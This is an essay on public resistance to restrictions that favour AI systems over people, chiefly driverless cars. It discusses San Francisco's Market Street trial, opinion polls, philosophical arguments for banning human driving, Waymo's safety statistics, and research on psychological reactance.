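# Public backlash to restrictions during a transition to AI systems

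## What counts as restricting people in favour of AI

A restriction in favour of AI is a rule or design that bans, limits or removes a human way of doing something so that an AI system does it instead. For example, a city might consider closing its centre to human-driven cars but not to driverless ones. The council may have good reason to do this, such as evidence that driverless cars crash less often. The rule would burden residents who drive there and people who drive there for a living, and their response will affect whether it stays in place and whether it makes anyone safer. Some of them may also be right that the rule is a mistake.

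No city appears to have gone that far. The closest case is probably Market Street, the main street of downtown San Francisco. The city barred private cars from part of it in 2019, hoping to protect cyclists and speed up public transport, according to Mass Transit's *Waymo, Uber and Lyft could expand operations on Market Street*. In August 2025 it began a trial that let in Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and the "black car" services of Uber and Lyft, which have human drivers. Under the timetable in City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Announces Next Phase of Waymo Operations on Market Street*, Waymo could carry passengers from 9am to 4pm and from 7pm to 6am, while the black cars were limited to the evening and night. The trial therefore excluded human drivers doing the same work as Waymo's cars for seven hours of the working day.

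The legal position was less clear than this suggests. Waymos and black cars both count as commercial vehicles, which the 2019 rule never covered, according to KQED's *Advocates Warn of Dangerous and Chaotic Market St*, and ordinary taxis kept their access throughout. The timetable gave the AI its advantage, which probably did not last, because the city's transport agency was ready to drop the limits on hours from mid-December 2025 if its board agreed. Still, the case shows that a city can favour an AI system over people without banning anyone.

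### From a default to a ban

The mildest form of restriction is a default with an opt-out, where the AI system does the job unless the person asks for a human. In late 2026, many companies' helplines send every caller to a chatbot and transfer those who insist on a human. The restriction is less mild when the opt-out is hard to find, since a caller who cannot work out how to reach a person has in practice lost the human service.

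A charge can restrict people by making the human option more expensive without removing it. Airlines have long charged customers more to book by telephone with an agent, and a city could similarly charge only human-driven cars to enter its centre. No government seems to levy such a charge in late 2026. An ordinary congestion charge would not qualify, because it would apply to driverless cars too. *Please let the robots have this one*, an article in the magazine The Argument, recommends this ordinary kind of charge to people who worry that robotaxis will clog the streets.

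A duty to use AI leaves people with their task but takes away their choice to do it without AI. Employers already impose such duties. In April 2025, the chief executive of the software company Shopify told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation of everyone there.

Removing a human service takes away the person at the counter or in the cab without forbidding the public anything. Los Angeles and Washington, DC were both considering driverless trains in October 2026, according to Planetizen's *From robotaxis to robotrains* (2026), but the projects still needed approval and would take years. Passengers might lose someone to turn to, though they would lose no freedom to drive, since they never drove the trains. People do seem to mind losing human help. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May 2026 poll of 1,112 US adult citizens, 49% picked the lack of human assistance as a disadvantage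 of a driverless taxi.

No country bans human driving outright, but the legal scholars Seidman and Gaon (2020), in *A Future without Human Driving*, argued that less human driving would on the whole be good for society and urged regulators to introduce a ban gradually. They favoured going slowly because of what driving means to people. Cars have a symbolic importance beyond their use. Driving is also a form of social life in which strangers of every temperament have to accommodate one another, and it is unusually equal because nearly everybody holds the same licence and shares the same road.

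This order of severity is only rough. A high enough charge keeps low-income drivers out as surely as a ban does, and a ban that covers one street for a few hours may barely affect most people.

### Four outcomes that can come apart

Whether a restriction "worked" can mean several things, including whether it avoided backlash, which is organised or widespread public action against a restriction or its sponsors. Backlash alone doesn't show why people are acting. They may resent a lost freedom, but they may also have lost income, distrust the sponsor or have found a real flaw in the rule. SFist's *Lurie's decision to open Market to Waymo* (2026) reports that transit advocates objected to the mayor's plan for Market Street and Uber threatened to sue. Uber was a competitor asking for the access that Waymo had, and the mayor later widened access for the human-driven services. All of this could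 have happened without any motorists being angry.

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has the right to make a rule and that they ought to obey it. Compliance is doing what the rule requires, whether or not one accepts it. Inferring one from the other is often a mistake. An employee may think her manager has no right to tell her how to write a report, yet open the required AI tool every morning because her pay depends on it. People also break rules they support. Bans on texting at the wheel have wide support among drivers, but many supporters text anyway, and police catch few of the people who break the bans.

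Compliance with a rule can also change even when the rule stays the same. Private cars remained illegal on the restricted part of Market Street after the trial began, but in April 2026 the city's supervisors heard that more of them were driving there. One supervisor, Myrna Melgar, thought drivers had taken the new exemptions as permission for everyone. Her evidence was partly what she had seen from her bicycle, so it can't reliably show how large the effect was. Authorised ride-hailing traffic came to only about ten vehicles an hour, and SFist found that Waymo was not picking up passengers on the street because its cars would have had to double-park. Eight months in, a policy the mayor had designed around driverless cars had therefore produced no driverless pick-ups there and may have weakened the ban on private cars. The transport agency planned to keep collecting data until autumn 2026,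 according to SFMTA's *Mid-Market Street Loading Evaluation*.

The outcome that matters most, at least where safety is the reason for the restriction, is the pace of a safe transition. This means how quickly harm falls as AI takes over a task, after accounting for delays from repeal and harm from moving before the AI is ready. High compliance does not guarantee a good pace. On 17 November 2026 California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". The company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The service was already mature, completing about 51,000 driverless rides a day in the state in September, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). A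 study published in July by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had also found that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than human-driven ones. Vehicles with a good average record can still be dangerous at roadworks. If California had reserved a freeway for driverless taxis at the start of November, every human driver might have obeyed, and the road would still have stood more or less empty from the 17th until the state repealed the rule.

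### What people oppose when they oppose AI

"AI backlash" can mean dislike of AI systems themselves, opposition to their arrival in a town or trade, or opposition to losing a human freedom. Many people hold more than one of these attitudes, but they call for different responses. Driverless cars are useful for comparing the three because pollsters have asked about them in several ways. Better evidence of safety might persuade someone who thinks the cars are dangerous, but it does not help a taxi driver who is about to lose her income, and it may do little to persuade someone who wants to keep driving.

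Dislike is the best documented. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 71% of US adults said they would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, and 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable. Much of this seems to be a judgement about safety. In YouGov's May survey, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in than a driverless car, and 7% thought the driverless car was safer. When the comparison was with a car they drove themselves, the figures were 72% and 8%. More people expected widespread driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries (34%) than to decrease them (21%).

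It is less clear that dislike of driverless cars will fade as they spread. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* describes a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. Nearly 72% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would feel comfortable riding alone in one, against 21% of those who had not. But people who already felt comfortable were presumably more likely to take a ride, so the gap overstates how much riding changes people's opinions. According to Gizmodo's *Most Americans Believe Driverless Cars Are Coming for Everyone Else*, a Gallup survey in autumn 2025 found that 31% of Americans expected driverless cars to be common within five years, up from 19% in 2018. Gallup also found that confidence in the cars' safety fell over the same period.

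Opposition to AI's arrival has more to do with its effects on a place and its jobs. A resident may fight a data centre over its water use without minding chatbots. In the YouGov survey, 51% opposed letting driverless taxis operate in their own city or town and 31% supported it. The most common disadvantages people saw in the taxis were job losses for human drivers and technical malfunctions, at 59% each. British opinion seems at least as negative. In a January 2026 poll of 5,168 adults by YouGov (2026), apparently 62% thought fully driverless cars should not be allowed on British roads and 20% thought they should.

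This sort of opposition often leads to restrictions on the AI. In September 2026, four Minneapolis councillors proposed requiring a licensed, paid human monitor in every self-driving car (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). Waymo called the plan a "de facto ban". Nobody in Minneapolis was about to lose the right to drive, so the dispute is little evidence of how people would behave if they were.

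People can oppose losing a human freedom without holding either of the other attitudes. Someone might take a Waymo home every Friday and still be furious at a law that banned her from driving her own car into town. Psychologists use the term reactance for the motivation to win back a freedom that seems threatened or lost, which people feel as anger and counter-argument. The Argument describes people who already worry that governments will take human driving away once driverless cars are safer than human drivers, and answers that a government can allow a good thing without requiring it. That answer is fair, but it won't reassure people in a city that does plan to require driverless cars.

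There is little direct evidence on this third attitude, and most of it is old. The clearest figure comes from a survey of more than 1,600 people by IAM RoadSmart, a British road-safety charity, apparently from around 2019. In that survey, 82% disagreed or strongly disagreed with banning all human drivers once fully autonomous vehicles were widely available, according to Motor1's *Seven in 10 would not feel safe in a self-driving car*. An American internet poll from about 2015 found 71% against laws restricting human-driven cars and 27% in favour, though Shandrow, who reported it in *Poll*, called it "notably unscientific".

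Even the 82% is hard to interpret. In the same survey, 70% said they would feel unsafe in a fully self-driving car, which is a reason to reject the ban even for people who care little about freedom. A better question would stipulate that the AI is safer and then ask about giving up control. A poll for the car-valuation company Kelley Blue Book, apparently from 2016, came close. As the reporter Hawkins described it, 80% said humans should always have the option to drive themselves, but only 51% chose more control over a safer road. If those figures are right, convincing evidence of safety might end a good part of the resistance, but a large part would remain. This is only one old poll, though, so the evidence is weak.

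Recent surveys address the subject only indirectly. In a May 2025 poll by YouGov (2025), about 51% of British adults apparently said they would generally prefer to drive themselves on typical car journeys, while 40% preferred to have another person drive them and 3% to take a driverless car. About 68% of respondents to the survey in *Urban Mobility in the Age of Automation* (2023) would miss the joy of driving and being in control. Yet only 9% of consumers in GWI's *Autonomous vehicles* named loss of control or enjoyment as their biggest concern about the cars, against 36% for safety and reliability. These results may be compatible, because people who would rather drive lose nothing when driverless cars go on sale. They have little reason to name that loss as their biggest concern until somebody proposes a ban on human driving.

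The most suggestive recent evidence comes from Batur and Pendyala, who found that three in four Americans wanted to be able to take manual control of an autonomous vehicle if something went wrong. The same share thought communities should have a say in how transport uses AI. People who had ridden in the cars wanted both just as much as people who had not, although they trusted the technology far more. This is some reason to doubt that familiarity will reduce the wish for control as it might reduce fear. However, the question about manual control concerned emergencies, and wanting an emergency override is different from wanting to do the everyday driving.

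Nobody seems to have put the planner's question to a representative sample in 2025 or 2026. None of the 21 questions YouGov published from its May survey concerns limits on human driving. Researchers also have no population to study that has lost the right to drive to an AI system. Predictions about such a restriction therefore rest largely on inference from mandates with recorded results, such as those on seat belts, helmets, smoking, vaccines and home heating. One weakness of this comparison is that seat-belt laws still let people drive.

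## Deciding whether a restriction is justified

People may resist a ban on human driving because it is a bad idea, so a planner should decide whether the ban is justified before asking how to make it acceptable. Some philosophers have argued for one. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argued that it is unethical to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers, and that human driving should become illegal once driverless cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do. They compared a person who drives after that point to a drunk robot. Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also concluded that the law should keep human-driven cars out of regular traffic once autonomous cars are significantly safer, and proposed a way to reconcile keen drivers to this.

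The case has roughly four premises:

1. Driving imposes a serious risk of death and injury on other people, who have not agreed to it.
2. A much safer substitute exists.
3. It is wrong to impose a serious and avoidable risk on others for the sake of convenience or pleasure.
4. The state may forbid people to do this.

These premises show at most that the state may outlaw human driving. Whether it should do so also depends on practical matters, such as whether voters would soon repeal the ban.

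The argument for requiring self-driving cars is stronger than the usual argument for requiring motorcycle helmets because it concerns danger to other people. A helmet mostly protects the rider, and some US states let adults ride without one. The legal scholar Dorf (2016) considered turn signals a closer comparison in *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?* Few cars had them before the 1940s, and hand signals still work, but hardly anyone now defends a right to drive without them.

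### Objections to the argument

The first premise is less obvious than it sounds. Cars kill people, but any one driver is very unlikely to kill anybody, and people impose small, avoidable risks on each other all the time. Someone who jogs on the pavement instead of on a treadmill might knock over a pedestrian, yet hardly anyone thinks she wrongs the people she runs past. Most people also see nothing wrong with driving for fun. A pleasure drive arguably adds more avoidable risk than driving the same distance to work, because the alternative is staying at home, which endangers almost nobody, while taking a driverless car to work would still pose some risk. So if pleasure drives are permissible, it is hard to see how driving to work could be wrong.

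Müller and Gogoll deny that the risk from traffic is negligible, and they think people do not accept risks of this size without some compensation. Pedestrians now benefit from traffic through things like deliveries and lifts, but driverless cars could provide the same benefits with less danger. Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, go further and accept that driving on public roads merely for pleasure is often wrong already. Few people will believe that, so a better reply may be that the state makes rules for all drivers at once, and the tiny risk each driver poses can add up to dozens of deaths a year in a large city.

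Bhargava and Berkey specify what would count as a substitute for ordinary cars. They have in mind driverless cars that never need human attention on any road. These would have to be as easy to get as ordinary cars, cost about the same, serve people's purposes as effectively and reliably, and impose less risk on others. Waymo's cars do not qualify because they carry passengers only within set service areas. Sparrow and Howard ask only for cars that can handle cities and sealed country roads, but no driverless service appears to offer even that in late 2026.

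The condition about cost is hard to meet because it applies to each person separately. Bhargava and Berkey point out that an extra five dollars might add little to the cost of a long trip but a lot to the cost of a trip to the supermarket. Someone with an old car that she has paid off may find any alternative expensive, and Sparrow and Howard cite figures showing that the average American car was 11.4 years old. Both pairs of philosophers therefore do not call for an immediate ban on all human driving. Bhargava and Berkey would ban the production and sale of new human-driven cars for public roads and let people keep using old ones for a time. This would solve much of the cost problem, but human driving would continue for a decade or more.

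Driverless cars improve access for people who cannot drive, including many older and disabled people, but a rule that stops their neighbours driving adds little to that benefit. Improved access is therefore a weak defence of the rule.

A self-driving car could be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers, because a small share of drivers, many of them young or reckless, cause most fatal crashes. A careful driver who had to use such a car would be in more danger than before, and the people around her might be too. Sparrow and Howard expect that engineers who can build a car safer than the average driver will soon build one safer than the best driver. They add that waiting until then would risk many lives to avoid risking a few. This is a good reason to allow the cars early, but a weaker reason to require careful drivers to use them.

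Dependence on a few firms is also a safety problem. Sparrow and Howard note that all cars running the same software effectively have the same driver, so one fault can affect a whole fleet. Regulators may then have to stop the whole fleet, as California did on its freeways in November 2026. A city without human drivers would have had no replacement. Operators would also know where everyone goes. The law could limit what data they keep and require several competing suppliers, but a planner would need to have those rules working before a ban took effect.

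Even a perfectly safe and cheap driverless car would not replace driving for people who enjoy it, or who value it for the social reasons that Seidman and Gaon describe. Bhargava and Berkey call this loss modest. They compare it with the pleasure of drinking, which does not excuse drunk driving, and they would let enthusiasts drive on private roads and racetracks. The comparison works if a sober human driver is much more dangerous than a driverless car, but it is less convincing if the difference is small. "Modest" is also Bhargava and Berkey's own estimate of what driving is worth to other people.

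Opponents can also accuse defenders of a ban of inconsistency, because there has been little public demand for compulsory devices that stop cars from speeding, even though these would save many lives. Sparrow and Howard reply that a speed limiter takes something away from a car, while driverless technology frees people from having to drive, so the public will have less sympathy for people who refuse it. Their reply is a prediction about public opinion, and it suits an optional feature better than a ban, which most people in the IAM RoadSmart survey opposed.

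### Whether the state may force people to give up control

Some liberals, following John Stuart Mill, hold that the state may forbid only conduct that violates other people's rights. They could accept that people ought to use the safer car and still deny that the law should require them to. Their position depends on whether an ordinary sober driver violates anyone's rights, and so on the dispute about how serious the risk is.

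A German government ethics commission considered whether people could be required to use automated vehicles. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), accepted that introducing automated collision prevention might be ethically required. But the commission thought a legal duty to use fully automated transport was ethically questionable if it meant submitting to "technological imperatives", and that a general gain in safety could not justify such a duty by itself. It wrote that "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom" and left the balance to democratic decision and fundamental rights.

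Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, went further in TUM's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. Engineers had told the commission that driving becomes less safe when humans intervene. Lütge still said that people have a basic right not to have to submit to technology, and so must be able to switch off the automated control.

Part of the commission's reasoning does not address the argument about harm to third parties. The commission objected to a state that forces citizens to be safe for their own good, and defended the freedom to make unreasonable choices. Yet one of its examples of such a choice was an aggressive driving style, which endangers other people. In a passage about programming cars for unavoidable collisions, it also cited compulsory vaccination as an example of a rule that lowers everyone's risk. Bhargava and Berkey use the same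 comparison to defend a ban on new human-driven cars.

The commission also worried that people would lose skills they no longer practised, that hackers could attack a connected road system, and that central control of all vehicles might make total surveillance possible. Better crash statistics do not remove any of these worries. The most reasonable reading is probably that safety can help justify compulsion, but a government must also show it has dealt with what people lose.

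Compulsion is harder to defend if a milder measure would work. Bhargava and Berkey suggest tax credits for driverless cars, an extra tax on new human-driven ones, and a government buyback of old cars. Sparrow and Howard expect insurance to become cheaper for people who give up driving, which could reduce human driving without any law. Defenders of a ban on human driving can reply that these measures would leave some dangerous drivers on the road, perhaps including those least willing to stop. This is possible, but it would justify taking licences from dangerous drivers before banning everyone from driving.

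### The safety record

Whether the substitute is much safer is partly a question of fact, and there is now a good deal of evidence. The strongest evidence concerns one company, Waymo, which also produced the largest dataset. That dataset, *Safety Impact*, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The second percentage is based on small numbers, since it implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

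The size of the reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. It reports 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. These figures matter most for the argument about third parties. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, with 88 compared with an expected 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so in some of these a person presumably drove into the back of a Waymo.

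*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) analyzed crashes from all US driverless operators. It found a mix of crashes consistent with large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but it did not use mileage data, so it cannot show how often any of the cars crash.

Waymo built its comparison group from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It included only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and gave more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo raised the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. This adjustment favours Waymo, but a rough calculation suggests that the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without it. Waymo made no such adjustment for serious injuries.

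The comparison has other weaknesses. The human average includes drunk and reckless drivers, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) identifies as a limitation of company safety claims in general. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a rate for sober drivers only. It also could not adjust for time of day, and its cities have little snow. The figures exclude freeways, so they would be of little help to a city considering closing a freeway to human drivers.

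Waymo's cars are also newer than most. Working with Waymo, the reinsurance company Swiss Re accounted for this in a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Newer cars therefore seem to explain little of the difference.

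The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, provides a more independent check. Its July 2026 study covered about 50 million miles and found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The gap was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports. Austin appears to have been an exception, judging by Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). A planner should therefore not assume that a national average will hold locally.

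Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was not convinced by the study and complained that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The complaint has some merit. Operators must report crashes to the federal safety regulator, but *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that early reports can be incomplete and that several may describe the same crash. Crash counts also can't show risk without data on how far the cars drove. Waymo publishes its mileage, but if a ban pushed people into the cars of a company that did not, outsiders couldn't check whether those people were safer.

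None of this evidence shows how many deaths driverless cars would prevent. Waymo includes deaths in its category for serious injuries but gives no separate death rate, because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. Human drivers, at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, their true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1. It would take about a billion miles without a death to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.3.

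Indirect evidence suggests that deaths would fall. Waymo's driving system cannot be drunk or tired, and the company designs it to keep to the speed limit. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But this is weaker evidence than a record of real deaths would be, because it comes from a simulation that the company ran on its own product.

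### An example city

Suppose people in a city drive 5 billion miles a year, with 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or 60 deaths a year. The US rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 in recent years. If AI drove every mile, with 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be 15 deaths a year, which is 45 fewer. If the city has a million drivers, a ban on human driving would restrict about 22,000 people for each life saved per year.

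The AI rate of 0.3 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| AI deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths a year | Lives saved a year | Drivers restricted per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 55 | about 18,000 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 45 | about 22,000 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 30 | about 33,000 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 15 | about 67,000 |
| 1.2 | 60 | 0 | no lives saved |
| 1.5 | 75 | 15 more deaths | no lives saved |

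The bad outcomes matter more than the good ones because AI can prevent at most the deaths that human drivers now cause. Lowering the AI's death rate from 0.3 to 0.1 would save only another 10 lives a year. If the planner thought rates of 0.3 and 1.5 were equally likely, the ban would save 15 lives a year on average, but it would have an even chance of causing 15 extra deaths a year. It would probably be better to wait for more evidence, or to restrict driving in one district first.

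The calculation can also be used to judge roughly whether an individual driver's risk is negligible. Each driver who refuses to switch adds about one chance in 22,000 a year of a death that AI would have prevented, or about one in 440 over fifty years of driving. Drivers' own deaths are not part of the third-party argument, and if half of the dead were other people, the fifty-year figure would be about one in 900. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that justifies a ban, but it is presumably a much larger risk than anyone imposes on others by jogging.

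The figures leave out injuries, which are far more common than deaths and would strengthen the case. People might also travel more once they no longer had to drive. Sparrow and Howard cite an estimate that new trips by non-drivers, older people and people with medical conditions could increase the miles travelled by up to 14%. In the example, the number of deaths from AI driving would then rise from 15 to about 17, which makes little difference to the result.

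The number of lives a ban would save depends heavily on what milder measures could achieve. Alcohol-impaired crashes accounted for 28% of US road deaths in 2016. If the city could prevent all of those deaths by other means, human drivers would cause about 43 deaths a year, and the ban would save 28 lives instead of 45. If people voluntarily moved half their driving to AI, banning the rest would save only 22 or 23. A planner who compares the ban with doing nothing will therefore overestimate how many lives it would save.

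### What to check before going on

A planner should begin with evidence of the benefit to third parties, including pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. The evidence should come from the kinds of road and weather that the restriction covers, and somebody other than the operator should have checked it. There is already strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on surface streets in Phoenix or Los Angeles. The evidence is weaker for freeways, snow and most other companies' cars.

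The substitute must also be available to everyone the rule affects, and a citywide average can hide gaps. The planner needs to know whether a night-shift cleaner on the edge of the city can get a car at 4am at a price she can afford, whether a wheelchair user can board it, and whether a plumber can carry his tools. The planner should also know how these people would travel if a regulator suspended the fleet. In late 2026, a citywide ban on human driving would probably fail this check anywhere, but a ban on a few central streets might pass if buses and other routes stayed open.

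Finally, the planner should have good reason to think that milder means have failed or would fail. This requires an estimate of what each alternative would achieve, including better enforcement against drunk driving, safety devices in human-driven cars, and subsidies for people who switch, but not years of trying them all while people die. For example, automatic emergency braking roughly halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, but those are only about a quarter of all crashes, according to Waymo. It would therefore prevent about one crash in eight, far fewer than replacing the driver might, though with much less loss of freedom. If the planner cannot estimate how many more lives a ban would save than the best of these measures, it is too early to propose the ban.

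## Predicting how strongly people will resist

Even a justified ban on human driving could fail if enough people fought it, so the planner also needs to predict how strongly they will resist. Most research on this question starts from the theory of reactance that the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966. The theory plausibly explains why one driver might be furious about a ban that her neighbour hardly minds. It is less useful for forecasting how many people will protest, because the effects in experiments are usually modest and few experiments took away anything important.

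### How losing a freedom leads to resistance

*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) says that people feel reactance only about freedoms they know exist and feel able to use. The freedom can lie in the future, so a 15-year-old who expects to learn to drive could react to a ban on driving much as a driver would. Someone who has never been able to drive has no such freedom to lose, but she might still be angry on her husband's behalf, since people also react when they see others lose a freedom.

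Next, something has to threaten or remove the freedom. In Brehm's terms, a charge on human-driven cars would threaten the freedom to drive by making it harder to use, while a complete ban would eliminate it. The strength of the reactance depends partly on how important the freedom is to the person. Brehm expected people to react more strongly when nothing else met the same need, as when a hungry person loses the only food available, but researchers have hardly tested this.

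Reactance should also grow with the size of the threat. A ban that covers all roads takes away more than a ban that covers one street, and an order is more threatening than a suggestion. Experiments support the idea that severe threats produce more reactance than mild ones. The few studies on whether reactance depends on the share of a person's freedoms at stake have conflicting results.

Finally, Brehm thought that people react to what a threat implies for their other freedoms. A driver may not care about the three streets the city wants to close, but still fight the closure because she expects the city to close the rest later. A planner therefore can't predict resistance from the text of the rule alone. The driver may also be right, in which case the planner should not treat her expectation as a misunderstanding.

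Resistance also seems to depend on who is responsible for the restriction. *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) summarises Brehm's work and notes that people react more strongly to a superior's order than to a shop running out of a flavour of ice cream. Drivers will probably resent a road closure more if the council ordered it than if a flood caused it. Brehm also argued that people can resent an order to do what they already wanted to do. His example was a man who often plays golf on Sundays but loses his enthusiasm when his wife tells him he must play because she needs him out of the house. The example is invented, but it suggests that planners shouldn't assume everyone who likes driverless cars would support making them compulsory.

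People who feel reactance try to restore the freedom. The most direct way is defiance, which here would mean driving in the closed area anyway. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of underage American college students who drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. Most research still credits the law with reducing drinking and road deaths among young people in general, so a restriction can work even if it provokes defiance in some people.

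Many people would not risk a fine, but they could respond in other ways, several of which appear in Reynolds-Tylus (2019), *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*. They may want the forbidden thing more. For example, a resident who never thought much about driving may begin to miss it. They may attack the source of the restriction, such as by voting against the mayor or damaging driverless cars. Or they may do something similar that is still legal, such as driving for fun on country roads. This would move some of the danger out of the city, so the city's crash figures would not include it.

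Schumpe and Leander (2025) suggest in *Rebels for a Reason* that forbidding something can make it more attractive because people judge an activity to be a better means to one goal when it conflicts with another. A teenager who takes drugs at a party may expect to enjoy them more because her parents forbid them. If this is right, a substitute for a restricted activity should reduce resistance only if it serves the goal that the person cares about. For example, a driverless car could get people to work but would be a poor substitute for those who drive to feel independent.

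Reactance may fade when people see no way to get the freedom back, so the certainty of a rule can affect how strongly they resist. But Rosenberg and colleagues compare this state to learned helplessness, so planners should not mistake it for approval.

Earlier restrictions may make people more sensitive to new ones. In *The reactive spiral* (2024), some participants did a writing task designed to provoke reactance before they read a restrictive message on another subject, while others did a harmless task. The two groups did not differ significantly in their intentions afterwards. The provoking task affected intentions only indirectly, through more anger, a greater sense of threat and more negative attitudes. This is weak evidence, but a city that has just angered drivers with a parking scheme might reasonably wait before proposing a driving ban.

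### Measuring reactance

Brehm did not think anyone could measure reactance directly, and for decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects. If a campaign against drinking made students drink more, researchers attributed the increase to reactance, although the campaign might have failed for other reasons. Questionnaires have since improved the evidence.

Trait scales measure how prone someone is to reactance in general. The Hong Psychological Reactance Scale is probably the best known. In its shorter version, people rate how far they agree with 11 statements, including "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me" and "I become angry when my freedom of choice is restricted" (as worded in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*). Some psychologists doubt that such scales capture a distinct trait. Rosenberg and colleagues cite critics who think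 the scales may only measure emotion. They also cite a study in which a single underlying factor explained little of the variation in answers to the Hong scale.

State scales measure a person's reaction to a particular message or event. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen introduced the standard method in 2005. Participants rate from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them, and write down what they were thinking as they read it. Research assistants then split the written answers into separate thoughts, discard feelings and irrelevant remarks, and count the negative thoughts that remain.

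Dillard and Shen used experiments on flossing and student drinking to compare four accounts of reactance: counter-arguing alone, anger alone, both working separately, and both joined so closely that researchers cannot separate their effects. The last, called the intertwined model, fitted the data best. Reynolds-Tylus reports that a 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants also supported it.

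Researchers usually also ask whether people felt a threat to their freedom, using statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me". Otherwise they could mistake other annoyance, such as dislike of the message's grammar or font, for reactance. According to the theory, the sense of threat comes first and produces the reactance. In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) tested this sequence in an online experiment with 955 people and found strong evidence for it over the alternatives.

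The intertwined model still has critics. LMU Munich's *The Psychological Reactance Process Model* argues that it leaves unclear how emotions and thoughts interact. Brehm considered reactance a motivation, and Schumpe and Leander note that a measure built from anger and counter-arguments may not capture one.

This method also counts sound objections as signs of reactance, which is a more practical problem for the planner. If a resident reads about the ban and writes, "There are no driverless cars where I live," a research assistant would score this as a negative thought, just like "Over my dead body." But the resident's objection may be a good reason to change the plan, so the planner should read the objections as well as count them.

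The effects in this research are modest. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies from 2005 to 2024 and found a correlation of 0.20 between more threatening language and reactance. If scores are normally distributed, about 58% of people who read the more threatening message would be more reactant than the median participant, compared with 42% of people who read the milder one. Persuasion had a correlation of −0.23 with anger and −0.18 with negative thoughts, so anger accounted for only about 5% of the variation in persuasion and negative thoughts for about 3%.

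*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants in total, and reached broadly similar conclusions. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but fairly weak, and that results varied widely between experiments.

Planners can't use any of these figures to predict how many people would protest against a driving ban. Most of the studies concerned messages that participants could ignore, on topics like drinking or smoking. A ban restricts people much more, so it might make them far angrier, but it also gives them fewer ways to act on their anger.

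### Telling reactance apart from other objections

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better, even when nobody is forced to use either. *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions* (Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which people preferred a human forecaster to an algorithm that had outperformed the human. Someone with this aversion may refuse a driverless taxi even though she is free to take an ordinary one. Reactance, by contrast, does not require disliking the machine. Algorithm aversion is far from universal. *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024) cites evidence that people willingly delegate analytical tasks to machines but hesitate to delegate social and moral ones.

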